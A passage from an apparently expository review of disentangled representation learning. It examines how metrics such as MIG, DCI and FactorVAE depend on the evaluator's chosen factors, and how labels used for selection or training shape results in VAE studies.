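D_i is 1 if dimension i matters for only one factor, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. C_j is 1 if only one dimension matters for factor j, and 0 if all dimensions matter equally. The overall disentanglement score is a weighted average,

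$$D=\sum_i\rho_i D_i,\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\sum_j R_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}R_{ij}},$$

so unused dimensions hardly count. Overall completeness is the plain average of the C_j. Informativeness is the regressors' prediction error, which later comparisons often convert so that 1 is perfect.

The choice of regressor affects disentanglement scores and can change which model ranks higher. With a linear regressor, Eastwood and Williams gave an ordinary VAE a score of 0.67 and the β-VAE 0.66, but with a random forest the scores were 0.86 and 0.90.

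Three other scores are common. For the BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced, the evaluator collects pairs of images that share one factor and averages the absolute differences between their codes. A linear classifier then predicts the shared factor from that average. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) introduced the FactorVAE score, for which the evaluator holds one factor fixed across a batch, finds the latent dimension that varies least relative to its usual spread, and predicts the fixed factor from that dimension by majority vote. Both scores are prediction accuracies. The Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score measures how well each latent dimension predicts each factor on its own, then averages the gap between the best two dimensions across factors.

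Calculating any of these scores requires information about the factors as well as images and codes. MIG, DCI and SAP need the value of every listed factor for every test image, and the other two need images in which a chosen factor stays fixed. A model gets no credit for capturing factors missing from the list. Chen and colleagues scored models on dSprites, the shape images that Higgins and colleagues built, by size, rotation and the two position coordinates. They treated shape as noise, so a model could ignore it altogether without lowering its score. They also treated the person's identity as noise in a set of 3D faces.

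### Swapping the factors

Suppose that two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One code, the aligned code, is equal to the factors. A second code rotates them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}.$$

An evaluator lists z₁ and z₂ as the factors, draws 10,000 points and sorts each variable into 20 bins of 500 points. The entropy of each binned factor is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

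The first dimension of the aligned code carries all 4.32 bits of information about z₁. The second is independent of z₁, although a sample of this size will show about 0.03 bits of accidental dependence. The gap between these two values, divided by the entropy of z₁, is therefore about 0.99, and the result is the same for z₂.

In the rotated code, both dimensions have an absolute correlation of 0.71 with z₁. Two Gaussians with correlation ρ have a mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.5 bits here, and binning lowers it slightly. Both dimensions have the same mutual information with z₁, so the gap is 0 apart from sampling error. Smaller rotations reduce the gap less. For an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the gap before binning is log₂(cot θ), which is 2.5 bits at 10 degrees and 0.8 bits at 30 degrees.

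A second evaluator lists u₁ and u₂ as the factors. These are also independent standard Gaussians, and z₁ and z₂ are a 45-degree rotation of them, so the same calculation applies with the roles reversed.

| Code | MIG if z₁ and z₂ are the factors | MIG if u₁ and u₂ are the factors |
|---|---|---|
| (z₁, z₂) | about 1 | about 0 |
| (u₁, u₂) | about 0 | about 1 |

The two evaluators have the same data and the same two codes but reach opposite conclusions about which code is disentangled. MIG measures how well a code agrees with a coordinate system the evaluator chose. The evaluator may have good reasons for that choice, but they have to come from outside the data and the code.

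DCI disentanglement and completeness swap in the same way. A linear regressor that predicts z₁ from u₁ and u₂ gives both dimensions weights of equal magnitude, so every P_ij and Q_ij is ½ and both scores are 0. Informativeness is perfect in all four cases because either code exactly determines either pair of factors. Eastwood and Williams acknowledged the problem for data that depend on a linear combination of factors with a spherically symmetric distribution, such as these Gaussians. Disentanglement and completeness then depend on an arbitrary rotation, and only informativeness remains valid.

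The example does not require Gaussian factors. A one-to-one rescaling of a single coordinate, even a nonlinear one, leaves its mutual information with other variables unchanged. If the rescaling also preserves the order of the values, each point stays in the same equal-sized bin. The alternative factors in the proof of the 2019 theorem differ from a rotation only by such rescalings, so a 45-degree version of that construction gives the same table when size and hue are uniformly distributed.

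### Codes with misleading scores

Even when everyone accepts the list of factors, a score can be misleading. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on dSprites, and it encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size in one dimension each but ignored orientation. With shape left off the list, it still scored 100 per cent on the BetaVAE metric. If two images share a size, the size dimension shows no difference between them, and the same is true for each position. If they share an orientation, all three dimensions show a difference, so the metric's classifier can identify orientation as the shared factor by elimination. In general, a code needs to capture only K − 1 of K factors for a perfect score.

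Kim and Mnih designed the FactorVAE score to close this loophole. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, found another one. They took three independent Gaussian factors and mixed all of them into every dimension:

$$\begin{aligned}c_1&=0.5z_1+0.4z_2+0.5z_3\\ c_2&=0.4z_1+0.5z_2+0.5z_3\\ c_3&=0.4z_1+0.4z_2+0.6z_3\end{aligned}$$

This code has a FactorVAE score of 1. Holding z₁ fixed leaves c₁ with 62 per cent of its usual variance and the other two dimensions with about 76 per cent. The majority vote depends only on which dimension varies least, so a small difference in the weights is enough to produce a score of 1.

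Counterexamples for SAP rely on its use of linear regression. With two factors uniform between −1 and 1, a code that raises each factor to the 15th power keeps them perfectly separate but scores only 0.32. A code with a spare dimension equal to z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ scores 0.98, although that dimension mixes both factors.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues make a weaker case against DCI. They describe a code with 11 factors and 11 dimensions in which each dimension has 80 per cent of its importance for one factor and 2 per cent for each of the others. They consider its disentanglement score of 0.6 too low, but a fifth of each dimension's importance is spread over other factors, and some users would want the score to reflect that. In another example, one dimension captures its factor well, the other captures hardly anything, and the score is 0.957. DCI's informativeness score is meant to expose such a gap,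 which is a good reason to report it alongside disentanglement and completeness.

Sepliarskaia and colleagues found no such failure in MIG, but they judged it by a narrower criterion, that each factor should affect only one dimension. The formula allows two factors to share a dimension. Suppose there are three sizes and three hues, each numbered from 0 to 2, and one dimension equals three times the size plus the hue. Its nine values determine both factors, so if the other dimensions contain only noise, MIG is close to 1. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem in trained models. With simple data and a large β, all the information about the factors can gather in one dimension and raise MIG. The researchers excluded such cases from their results.

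In *Enriching Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) compared the metrics on codes they constructed directly from the factors, without training a model. The table gives some of their results, where 1 is the best score on every metric.

| Constructed code | BetaVAE | FactorVAE | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | DCI informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
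| Misalignment | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redundancy | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rotated code gets a nearly perfect BetaVAE score but a poor MIG score. The misaligned code does not meet the definition of modularity that Zhang and Sugiyama use, which assigns each part of the code to a particular factor in advance. Because its DCI scores are perfect, each dimension must still follow a single factor, so the code must fail because its dimensions are matched to the wrong factors. Most researchers do not think the order of the dimensions matters, so they would not consider this code flawed.

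Zhang and Sugiyama also derive new metrics from logical definitions and prove that only a code with the defined property can get a perfect score. They measure modularity and informativeness separately because a constant code is perfectly modular but useless. Such metrics can close loopholes like the ones above, but they still compare the code with a list of factors, so using a different list would change their results too.

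*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's metrics, also tested them on constructed codes. The BetaVAE metric gave a perfect score to a code in which every dimension mixed two factors equally, because each factor affected a different pair of dimensions. DCI with a linear regressor scored pure noise above 0.3 on both disentanglement and completeness.

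The same review shows that a sensible code can score badly. Carbonneau and colleagues encoded each of four angles by its cosine and sine, which keeps the code continuous. The MIG was 0.0 because the two coordinates share the information equally, but DCI disentanglement with a random forest was 1.0. The code's rating therefore depends on whether the evaluator requires one dimension per factor, which Carbonneau and colleagues consider less important in many applications.

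These disagreements affect which models researchers keep. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code length on each of two image sets, then ranked the models by each metric. The rankings were often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. Researchers using different metrics would have chosen different models, sometimes even when the metrics were meant to measure the same property.

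### How architecture enters the scoring

The metrics were designed for codes in which each dimension is a single number. Newer models often use vectors or groups of numbers, so evaluators have to decide what counts as one unit of the code.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* describes an encoder that splits its output into ten vectors. Before calculating the FactorVAE and DCI scores, the researchers apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The only reason they give is that earlier papers did so. They also apply PCA to other methods with vector codes, and some reduction is hard to avoid with metrics designed for single numbers.

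The reduction can still alter the result. Suppose a vector meant for size varies strongly with size in one direction and slightly with hue in a perpendicular direction. Keeping only its first principal component would remove the trace of hue and make the vector look purer than it is. If a vector represents an angle by its cosine and sine, keeping one component would discard half the code. The VAEs in the same comparison output single numbers, which aren't reduced, so the scores for the two kinds of model are not strictly comparable.

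The same work shows how much a score can depend on whether a method's design matches the evaluator's list of factors. During training, the method recombines vectors from two images. Its attribute rule keeps the role of each position in the code fixed, while its object rule lets vectors change places. On Shapes3D, where the listed factors are attributes, replacing the attribute rule with the object rule lowered DCI disentanglement from 0.887 to 0.127. The object rule worked better on scenes with several objects.

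A different difficulty arises in *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a latent action model. Such a model learns from video without recorded actions by inferring a code for the change between two frames and using it to predict the second frame from the first. GDLAM divides this code into four groups of 32 numbers, and the paper scores it against five models with undivided codes. The paper calls this evaluation label-free, meaning that training used no factor labels, but the scoring uses seven recorded dimensions of a robot's action as labels, six for the movement of the arm's end and one for the gripper.

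One of their metrics is modularity. Let m_gk be the information that group g carries about factor k, and let k* be the factor about which it carries the most. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the modularity of the group is

$$\mathrm{Mod}_g=1-\frac{\sum_{k\neq k^*}m_{gk}^2}{(K-1)\,m_{gk^*}^2},$$

and the score is the average over groups. Yang and colleagues treat GDLAM's code as four groups and each competitor's code as one. They reason that the groups are the parts GDLAM learns to keep separate, and that the other models have no trained groups to score.

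This puts the undivided codes at a disadvantage, however well they separate the factors. For example, a code might have seven coordinates, each of which follows a different one of the seven action dimensions and no other, with all seven equally informative about their own dimension. This code's modularity depends on how its coordinates are grouped. It is 1 if each coordinate is scored separately, and 0.88 if the coordinates are divided into groups of two, two, two and one. If all seven form a single group, the modularity is 0, because that group carries equal information about all seven factors.

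Yang and colleagues report a modularity of 0.86 for GDLAM and between 0.45 and 0.58 for the other models. Some of that difference may come from the grouping, and scoring every model coordinate by coordinate would show how much. The MIG results, 0.68 for GDLAM against at most 0.37 for the others, are better evidence. The main text describes all the metrics as using the groups, but the appendix formulas apply MIG and DCI to single coordinates. If the researchers followed those formulas, the grouping did not affect GDLAM's lead in MIG. They also combined all the groups when measuring how much information the code contained about the action as a whole, so the grouping gave GDLAM no advantage there.

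### Labels from a vision-language model

For most real data, nobody has recorded the factors. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) identifies them with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model describes how pairs of videos differ, and a language model groups the descriptions into factors. The system then discards attributes that rarely come up, chooses a short set of values for each factor, and labels the videos. The vision-language model can also check which factors changed after someone edits the latent code.

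Barami and colleagues tested the automatic labels against human annotations of 100 clips of people talking. Accuracy was 1.00 for sex, 0.92 for background, 0.84 for hair colour, 0.72 for lighting and 0.63 for shirt colour. On two synthetic data sets, ranking disentanglement methods with the automatic labels gave almost the same order as ranking them with the recorded factors.

The method saves a great deal of labour, but the list of factors now depends on which differences the vision-language model describes, how the researchers prompt it, and how rare an attribute must be before they drop it. People can add factors that the model overlooked, which is useful but also lets the evaluator's preferences influence the list again. The agreement in rankings is evidence that automatic labels can replace the recorded ones, but it doesn't show whether the recorded factors were the right ones to list.

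Barami and colleagues also use the labels before scoring, to work out which latent dimensions belong to which factor, a step that people used to do by inspection. For one existing method, this automatic matching raised a score from 0.67 to 0.71 without changing the trained model.

An automatically generated list of factors can still make a result less circular. If the system that generated the list had no part in building the representation, and nobody uses its labels to train or select the model, then a good match does not merely recover factors the designer imposed.

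Kim and Mnih hoped for a metric that needs no list of factors, since unsupervised disentanglement is most useful where the factors are unknown. The theorem about unlabelled data implies that such a metric would give a code the same score whether the images came from the square program or its rival. It could still measure something else useful, such as whether separate training runs agree. Kim and Mnih suggested checking unsupervised metrics against a reliable supervised one, but that would make the evaluator's list the standard again.

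### When agreement is the right thing to measure

A metric's dependence on a list of factors is not a defect if those are the factors a user needs. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that a rectangle can be described by its length and width or by its diagonal and width, and they take the choice between the two as given. A glazier works with length and width, so a code aligned with the diagonal is less convenient for them, however well the diagonal describes the data. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise hold that the choice of factors depends on the application.

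On this view, a high score supports the claim that a code suits a purpose, and the evaluator can justify the list of factors by that purpose. GDLAM's seven action dimensions are well justified in this way, because they are the quantities through which the robot moves. That justification would not support the claim that the model had discovered the one true set of factors, since another user could have good reasons to list different ones.

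The purpose should also guide the choice of metric. Someone who only wants to read length and width from a code can use informativeness, and a rotated code is no worse if the readout can undo the rotation. Someone who wants to change one property of an image without disturbing the others needs separate dimensions for each listed factor, which DCI disentanglement measures more directly. Their code can use one dimension or two for an angle, so MIG would rule out codes that work for them.

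## Training studies that add labels by degrees

A purpose can justify scoring a model against a particular list of factors, but how much we learn about the model from the score depends on how much of that list was used to train it. Researchers have trained tens of thousands of models with different amounts of label information, from no labels to labels alone.

### Training without labels

In the 2020 article that restates the theorem about unlabelled data, Locatello and colleagues also trained 14,400 models on images alone, all with the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions. They compared six variants of the VAE. The β-VAE and AnnealedVAE limit how much information the code can carry, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise dependence between latent dimensions, and two versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlations between them. The researchers trained each method on eight image sets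 at six penalty strengths, with 50 runs per combination that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights.

The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over metrics and data sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. The combined share varied widely, and was 90 per cent for DCI disentanglement on SmallNORB, a set of images of toys, but only 5 per cent for the BetaVAE score on Cars3D, a set of images of cars. The published averages look slightly out of date, because the article's own breakdown averages 43 and 64 per cent and matches the published figures only when one metric and one data set are left out.

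Because of luck in the random seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one. A single high score from a model trained without labels therefore shows that a method can separate the factors, but not that it usually does. The full range of scores across seeds is better evidence of how such models behave. The study's conditions were fairly favorable to the methods, since the images were mostly synthetic and a small number of factors varied independently and uniformly. The study did not test other architectures or other kinds of data.

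### Choosing a model with labels

Because the seed matters so much, researchers have to choose among the runs. Locatello and colleagues first looked for a way to choose without labels. They tried the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the full VAE objective and an estimate of the dependence between latent dimensions, but none tracked the disentanglement scores consistently.

They then tested whether a good choice carries over from one case to another. In each trial they used a labelled score to pick the best method and penalty strength for one seed, then compared that setting with a random one on a different seed. The table shows how often the selected setting did at least as well as the random one.

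| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different metric | 62.1% | 52.7% |

The lowest figure, 52.7 per cent, is hardly better than chance, because ties count as wins. A random choice among the 36 combinations of method and strength would match the selected one about 3 per cent of the time, so a useless selection rule would succeed in about 51 per cent of trials. Labels helped mainly when the researchers had them for the data set and metric on which they would later judge the model. Even then, the procedure chose only a setting and did not distinguish good seeds from bad ones.

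Using a labelled score to choose the best finished run goes further, and it brings supervision into a nominally unsupervised method. Suppose that one run in ten produces a separate size dimension. A researcher who trains 50 models and keeps the one with the best score for size will almost certainly have such a model, since the chance that at least one run produces it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. The labels affect the reported result even though they change no weights, and a researcher with new images but no labels could not repeat the selection. Locatello and colleagues argue that, because labels used for selection could also have been used for training, the fair comparison would be with methods that train on labels.

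However, selection is a limited form of imposition. Picking one model out of 50 uses at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information from the labels, which is far too little to describe what size looks like in an image. So the chosen model must already have had its size dimension. If it scores about as well on new images, that is good evidence that training on the training images without labels can produce the dimension, but not that it tends to.

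Some papers still report only their best run. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trains every model from ten seeds but, for each family of models, reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. This selection uses no factor labels, so it isn't supervised, but reporting one seed hides the variation between seeds. The paper calls its protocol best-case and lists it as a limitation.

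In their few-labels study, Locatello and colleagues asked how many labels are needed to choose a model. They trained 23,040 models without labels, using four methods and four data sets, and scored each on a small labelled sample. With 100 labelled images (0.01 per cent of dSprites and 0.5 per cent of Cars3D), MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked the models much as most of the scores from 10,000 images did. SAP did worse with 100 labels because it trains a classifier for each pairing of a latent dimension with a factor, and one factor in Cars3D has 183 possible values.

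The labels could also be crude. Sorting each factor into at most five bins did no apparent harm, and giving each label a 10 per cent chance of being random had little effect. Labelling only two factors weakened the ranking more, but the ranking remained useful. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors coarsely rather than a few precisely. The result also suggests that supervision can easily go unnoticed, since a researcher who judges models by eye may supply as much information as 100 rough labels. However, the large and small samples use the same list of factors, so their agreement shows only that a few labels can replace many.

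### Choosing a model by agreement between runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to choose models without labels. The method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. It assumes that disentangled codes from one type of VAE resemble one another, while entangled codes differ in how they are entangled.

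For a pair of models, let R_ab be the strength of the relationship between dimension a of the first and dimension b of the second, ignoring its sign. Duan and colleagues measure it by rank correlation or by a sparse linear regression. The score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{d_1+d_2}\left[\sum_b\frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where the outer sums run over the dimensions that carry information about the image, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of such dimensions in the two models. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons. If two codes have the same two independent dimensions, perhaps in a different order or with reversed signs, the pair scores 1. If one code is a 45-degree rotation of the other, every correlation is about 0.7 and the pair scores about 0.35.

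Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models: six types of VAE, each with six settings and 50 seeds, on three data sets. On the two data sets with full labels, the average rank correlation between UDR and four labelled metrics was 0.54. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they compared models across settings as well as seeds. The labelled metrics correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so UDR agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed among themselves.

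One can describe colour by hue, saturation and brightness or by amounts of red, green and blue. A labelled metric penalises whichever description its labels don't use, whereas UDR can score either highly if the runs converge on it. However, Duan and colleagues report that UDR cannot find a single disentangled model among many entangled ones, and that it often favours models that encode only some of the factors, because such models tend to separate those factors more cleanly.

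The reason the runs agree determines whether their agreement is independent evidence of the true factors. Duan and colleagues rely on an explanation close to the one Burgess and colleagues gave for the β-VAE, in which training separates factors by how much they change the image, so repeated runs tend to separate position from size in the same way. On this account, the runs agree because they share a bias. If that bias favoured a particular mixture of size and hue, all the runs could learn that mixture and get a perfect score.

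*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) compares UDR with the mean correlation between the true factors and their matching latent dimensions. The two measures generally rise and fall together, but on one artificial data set, strong regularisation produced codes that were highly consistent across seeds but matched the true factors badly. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) reports a similar failure. Both papers still use UDR to choose settings, because a user without the true factors has few alternatives. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) also uses UDR to choose settings, for autoencoders trained on the internal activity of language models, and calls unsupervised selection "notoriously difficult".

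*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) measures how much the course of training differs between random seeds. In one example, the differences were smallest for networks with four latent dimensions, which was also the number of generative factors. This could help someone choose the number of latent dimensions, but a rotated code has four dimensions too, so the number alone does not identify the factors.

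Agreement between runs makes it unlikely that a result is an accident of one seed. Selecting a model by this agreement also doesn't use the evaluator's list of factors, so a high labelled score for that model is less circular than one for a model chosen by MIG. But the runs share a bias, so they are not many independent observations. The encouraging correlations with labelled metrics come from dSprites and Shapes3D, the kind of benchmark whose factors, according to Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, happen to suit the bias of VAEs.

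### Putting labels into the loss

In the other half of the few-labels study, Locatello and colleagues used the labels during training. They trained 28,800 models with the usual unsupervised objective and an added penalty on the labelled images. Writing S(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty for one image is

$$R_s=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big[z_i\log S(r_i)+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-S(r_i)\big)\Big].$$

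Here z_i is the recorded value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, r_i is the i-th latent dimension, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of the penalty with respect to r_i is S(r_i) − z_i, so training raises r_i when S(r_i) is below z_i and lowers it when S(r_i) is above. For example, if a square has size 0.8 and its size dimension r_i is 0, then S(r_i) is 0.5, and the penalty pushes r_i up towards 1.39, where S(r_i) reaches 0.8.

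The penalty ties each of the d factors to its own latent dimension, in order, starting with the first. On dSprites, which has five factors, the penalty covers the first five of the ten dimensions and leaves the other five free. A simpler squared-error penalty gave much worse results.

Locatello and colleagues arranged the mutual information between factors and latent dimensions in a matrix, with a row for each factor and a column for each dimension. They found that the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries fell as γ increased, which means each factor's information became more concentrated in its assigned dimension. MIG and DCI reward the same concentration, so a working penalty should raise these scores.

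The information matrix is diagonal because a training term assigns factors to numbered dimensions. Nothing else in training favours one order over another. Suppose two factors have 20 equally common values each, and a code stores the first factor in the second dimension and the second in the first. The code is perfectly disentangled and its MIG is 1, but all its information, 4.32 bits per factor, lies off the diagonal. Locatello and colleagues contrast their result with unsupervised methods, in which stronger regularisation did not make an information matrix more diagonal. But they describe that earlier matrix as comparing latent dimensions with one another, so the contrast is loose.

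The two uses of labels were compared on the same labelled images. Models trained with labels used 90 per cent of these images in the loss and the other 10 per cent to choose the best of 36 models. The other approach trained models without labels and used all the labelled images to choose among them. With 100 accurate labels, a method that trained on labels performed best in 70.5 per cent of trials, each with a randomly drawn metric and data set.

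The size of the advantage depends on which metric was used to select the competing models. Averaged over the four methods, training on 100 labels beat selection by SAP in about 76 per cent of paired comparisons, but beat selection by DCI in 63 per cent and by MIG in 60 per cent, so part of the overall advantage comes from SAP's weakness with small samples. With 1,000 labels, training beat selection by MIG in about 75 per cent of comparisons, because the extra labels improved training more than selection.

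Training on labels also kept its advantage when the labels were coarse (winning 64.8 per cent of trials) or noisy (67.5 per cent). It had no advantage when only two factors had labels and 100 images were labelled, winning exactly half of the trials, but it won 62.6 per cent with 1,000 labelled images. The weaker results with two labelled factors would fit a benefit mostly confined to those factors, but the test scores cannot confirm this because they average over labelled and unlabelled factors.

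### What came from the labels and what came from the images

If the labels alone produced the high scores, a network trained only on the labelled images should score as well. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training 240 encoders on the supervised penalty, with no decoder, reconstruction term or KL penalty. On SmallNORB, these encoders had lower DCI disentanglement than the models that also used unlabelled images.

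The likely reason is that 90 labelled images are too few to teach a large network how each factor appears in every combination with the others. Reconstructing many unlabelled images forces the model to encode what varies among them, and a few labels can then be enough to align its axes with the chosen factors. The labels specified which factors to represent, but the network learned from the images much of what it needed to recognise them in new cases. The comparison somewhat favours the mixed approach, because the researchers could choose from 36 models for each set of labels but from only six encoders trained on labels alone.

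This result rules out the simplest charge of circularity, that the model only reproduces its labels, but it does not settle the choice of axes. The square program and its rival produce identical images, so the unlabelled squares would be the same whichever program's factors someone had labelled.

In a second experiment, Locatello and colleagues changed the labels by shuffling the order of each factor's values before training. For instance, the six sizes in dSprites might receive the labels 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3 instead of 1 to 6. Each size still has its own label, so a dimension that matched the shuffled labels exactly would determine size. The disentanglement metrics ignore the order of values, so a code made of such dimensions could score as highly as before.

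In practice the scores fell markedly. The table shows how often training on 100 labels did better than unsupervised training followed by selection on 100 accurate labels. The ranges cover the four methods.

| Metric used to select the rival | Labels in natural order | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 54–65% | 31–40% |
| DCI disentanglement | 54–69% | 35–41% |
| SAP | 72–82% | 48–65% |

When the labels were shuffled, training on them became worse than selecting models by MIG or DCI, though it still beat selecting by SAP for three of the four methods. With 1,000 labels, the gap with MIG and DCI shrank to a few percentage points.

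Two explanations are plausible. One is that order lets a network fill gaps between labelled examples. With 90 training labels in total, each of the 40 orientations in dSprites has only about two, so an encoder has to infer much about one orientation from its neighbours. Shuffling makes the neighbours misleading, and having ten times as many labels makes the encoder less dependent on them. The other explanation is that the shuffled target conflicts with reconstruction. Because a VAE adds noise to its code, it does best when nearby codes stand for similar images, and a shuffled size dimension puts very different sizes next to each other.

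On either explanation, the labels conveyed an order as well as which images share a value, and the order helped because it matched gradual changes in the images. Labelling alone therefore did not guarantee a high score, since the same penalty worked well with a target that fitted the images and poorly with one that did not. Success with ordered labels is some evidence that the images and the network make size easy to encode in order. It does not show that the network would have given size its own dimension without the labels, because many other smooth quantities, including mixtures of size and hue, might be just as easy to encode.

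### Pairs that differ in one factor

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes a test, first published in 2021, of weak supervision on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube. The images have seven factors: three joint angles, two coordinates for the cube's position, and the cube's rotation and colour. Dittadi and co-workers trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. For the pairs they used the method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues, which averages the latent coordinates that differ least between the two images.

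Of the 540 models trained on pairs, 29 per cent had DCI disentanglement above 99 per cent. None of the 540 models trained on single images was disentangled. High scores in the first group alone would not show that the separation came from the imposed pairs, but the comparison with the second group shows that it did for this architecture and these images.

The method's performance also depended on how informative the pairs were. Dittadi saw performance drop dramatically when pairs differed in two factors instead of one. The method's guarantee covers pairs that differ in several factors, but assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. Dittadi adds that in the original experiments, too, at least half of the pairs differed in only one factor.

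Such pairs come close to identifying each axis in turn. The robot finger's pose, for example, can be described by its joint angles or by the position of its tip. Pairs in which one joint moves favour the joint angles, while pairs in which the tip moves along one axis would favour the tip's position. The pairs even seem to have overridden a pattern in the training images, where the finger never passes through the cube. When Dittadi varied one latent dimension at a time in highly disentangled models, the decoded images showed the finger passing through it.

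Weak supervision made it possible to choose models without labels. Most of the failed models had too strong a penalty and ignored the cube's rotation because it changes few pixels. They also reconstructed images less well, so a user could reject them by their reconstruction error. Reconstruction error was a poor guide for the purely unsupervised models, probably because a code can mix factors and still reconstruct every image. Once the pairs had aligned the code's axes with the factors, the main remaining fault was omitting a factor, which raises reconstruction error.

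### The case for open supervision

Locatello and colleagues consider labels a legitimate way to choose factors. They argue that researchers cannot avoid making some choice, so they should make it openly. A method without labels still depends on its architecture, its penalty and often somebody's judgement of which run looks best, and the effects of these can be hard to control. A set of 100 labels makes the designer's choice explicit. It is also cheap to collect if people can recognise the factors in the data, which Locatello and colleagues acknowledge is not always possible.

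Papers should also disclose how they use labels after training. Barami and colleagues, for example, use labels to match a trained model's latent dimensions to factors, so the labels determine which part of the code is credited with each factor. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses labels only to test how easily a classifier can predict the factors from the code. On Shapes3D, the classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled images was 89.0 per cent of its accuracy with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for the closest rival. Papers should report absolute accuracies alongside such ratios. Locatello and colleagues found that some models had high ratios simply because their classifiers did badly with any number of labels.

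The engineering case for supervision is strong. Someone who wants to control a cube's position and colour separately can reasonably choose the method that learns those factors most reliably, rather than wait for a network to discover them unaided. A high score on new images is evidence that training reached its target and that the code contains the factors in a form the metric's readout can recover. It is not evidence that the model would have formed or used those factors without supervision. The models trained without labels can provide evidence on that question, but only if researchers report all the runs.

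## Experiments that change the data or targets but keep the factors

Some VAEs trained without labels encode the factors of benchmark images in separate dimensions. This may be because factors such as size and position are easy for these models to detect in almost any images, or because the benchmarks have a feature that happens to align the model's axes with the factors. Researchers can test the second explanation by removing the suspected feature and leaving the factors unchanged. If the scores then collapse, the earlier success depended on that feature.

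### How a VAE comes to have preferred axes

Neither good reconstruction nor the round Gaussian prior favors one set of latent axes over another, because the decoder can undo any rotation of the code. Burgess and colleagues had suggested that VAEs favor particular axes because the encoder's noise is independent across latent dimensions. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, worked out how the noise has this effect. They assume that researchers adopted independent noise to make computation easier, hence the "accident" in the title.

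Let J_j be the change in the decoded image per unit change in latent dimension j. Noise with spread σ_j moves the image back and forth along J_j, so small noise in all the dimensions adds an average squared error of about

$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|J_j\|^2.$$

The KL penalty limits how small the noise can be. In the dimensions that carry information, the penalty depends on the noise almost entirely through the sum of −log σ_j, so a given penalty fixes the product of the spreads. (This approximation stayed within 3 per cent of the true penalty for at least 90 per cent of training in every case that Rolínek and colleagues checked.) The error is lowest when dimensions with a large effect on the image have little noise and dimensions with a small effect have more. With two dimensions, the best division leaves an error of

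$$2\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\,\|J_1\|\,\|J_2\|.$$

Since σ₁σ₂ is fixed, the error now depends only on the lengths of J₁ and J₂, and these change when the code rotates.

Rolínek and colleagues work through a decoder that outputs three numbers. In one code, J₁ is (4, −3, 5) and J₂ is (1, 1, −1), with squared lengths of 50 and 3. If σ₁σ₂ = 1, the error is 2√150, or 24.5. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the squared lengths 30.5 and 22.5, and the error rises to 52.4. The unrotated code does better because one dimension has nearly all the effect on the output, and the encoder can concentrate its precision there. Rotating the original code slightly, so that J₁ and J₂ are exactly perpendicular, gives the minimum error, about 23.2.

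PCA also finds perpendicular directions, and Zietlow and colleagues later proved, for a simplified objective, that a linear VAE learns the same axes. A nonlinear decoder is approximately linear around each image, so the argument suggests that the axes there follow the local principal components, the directions in which very similar images differ most.

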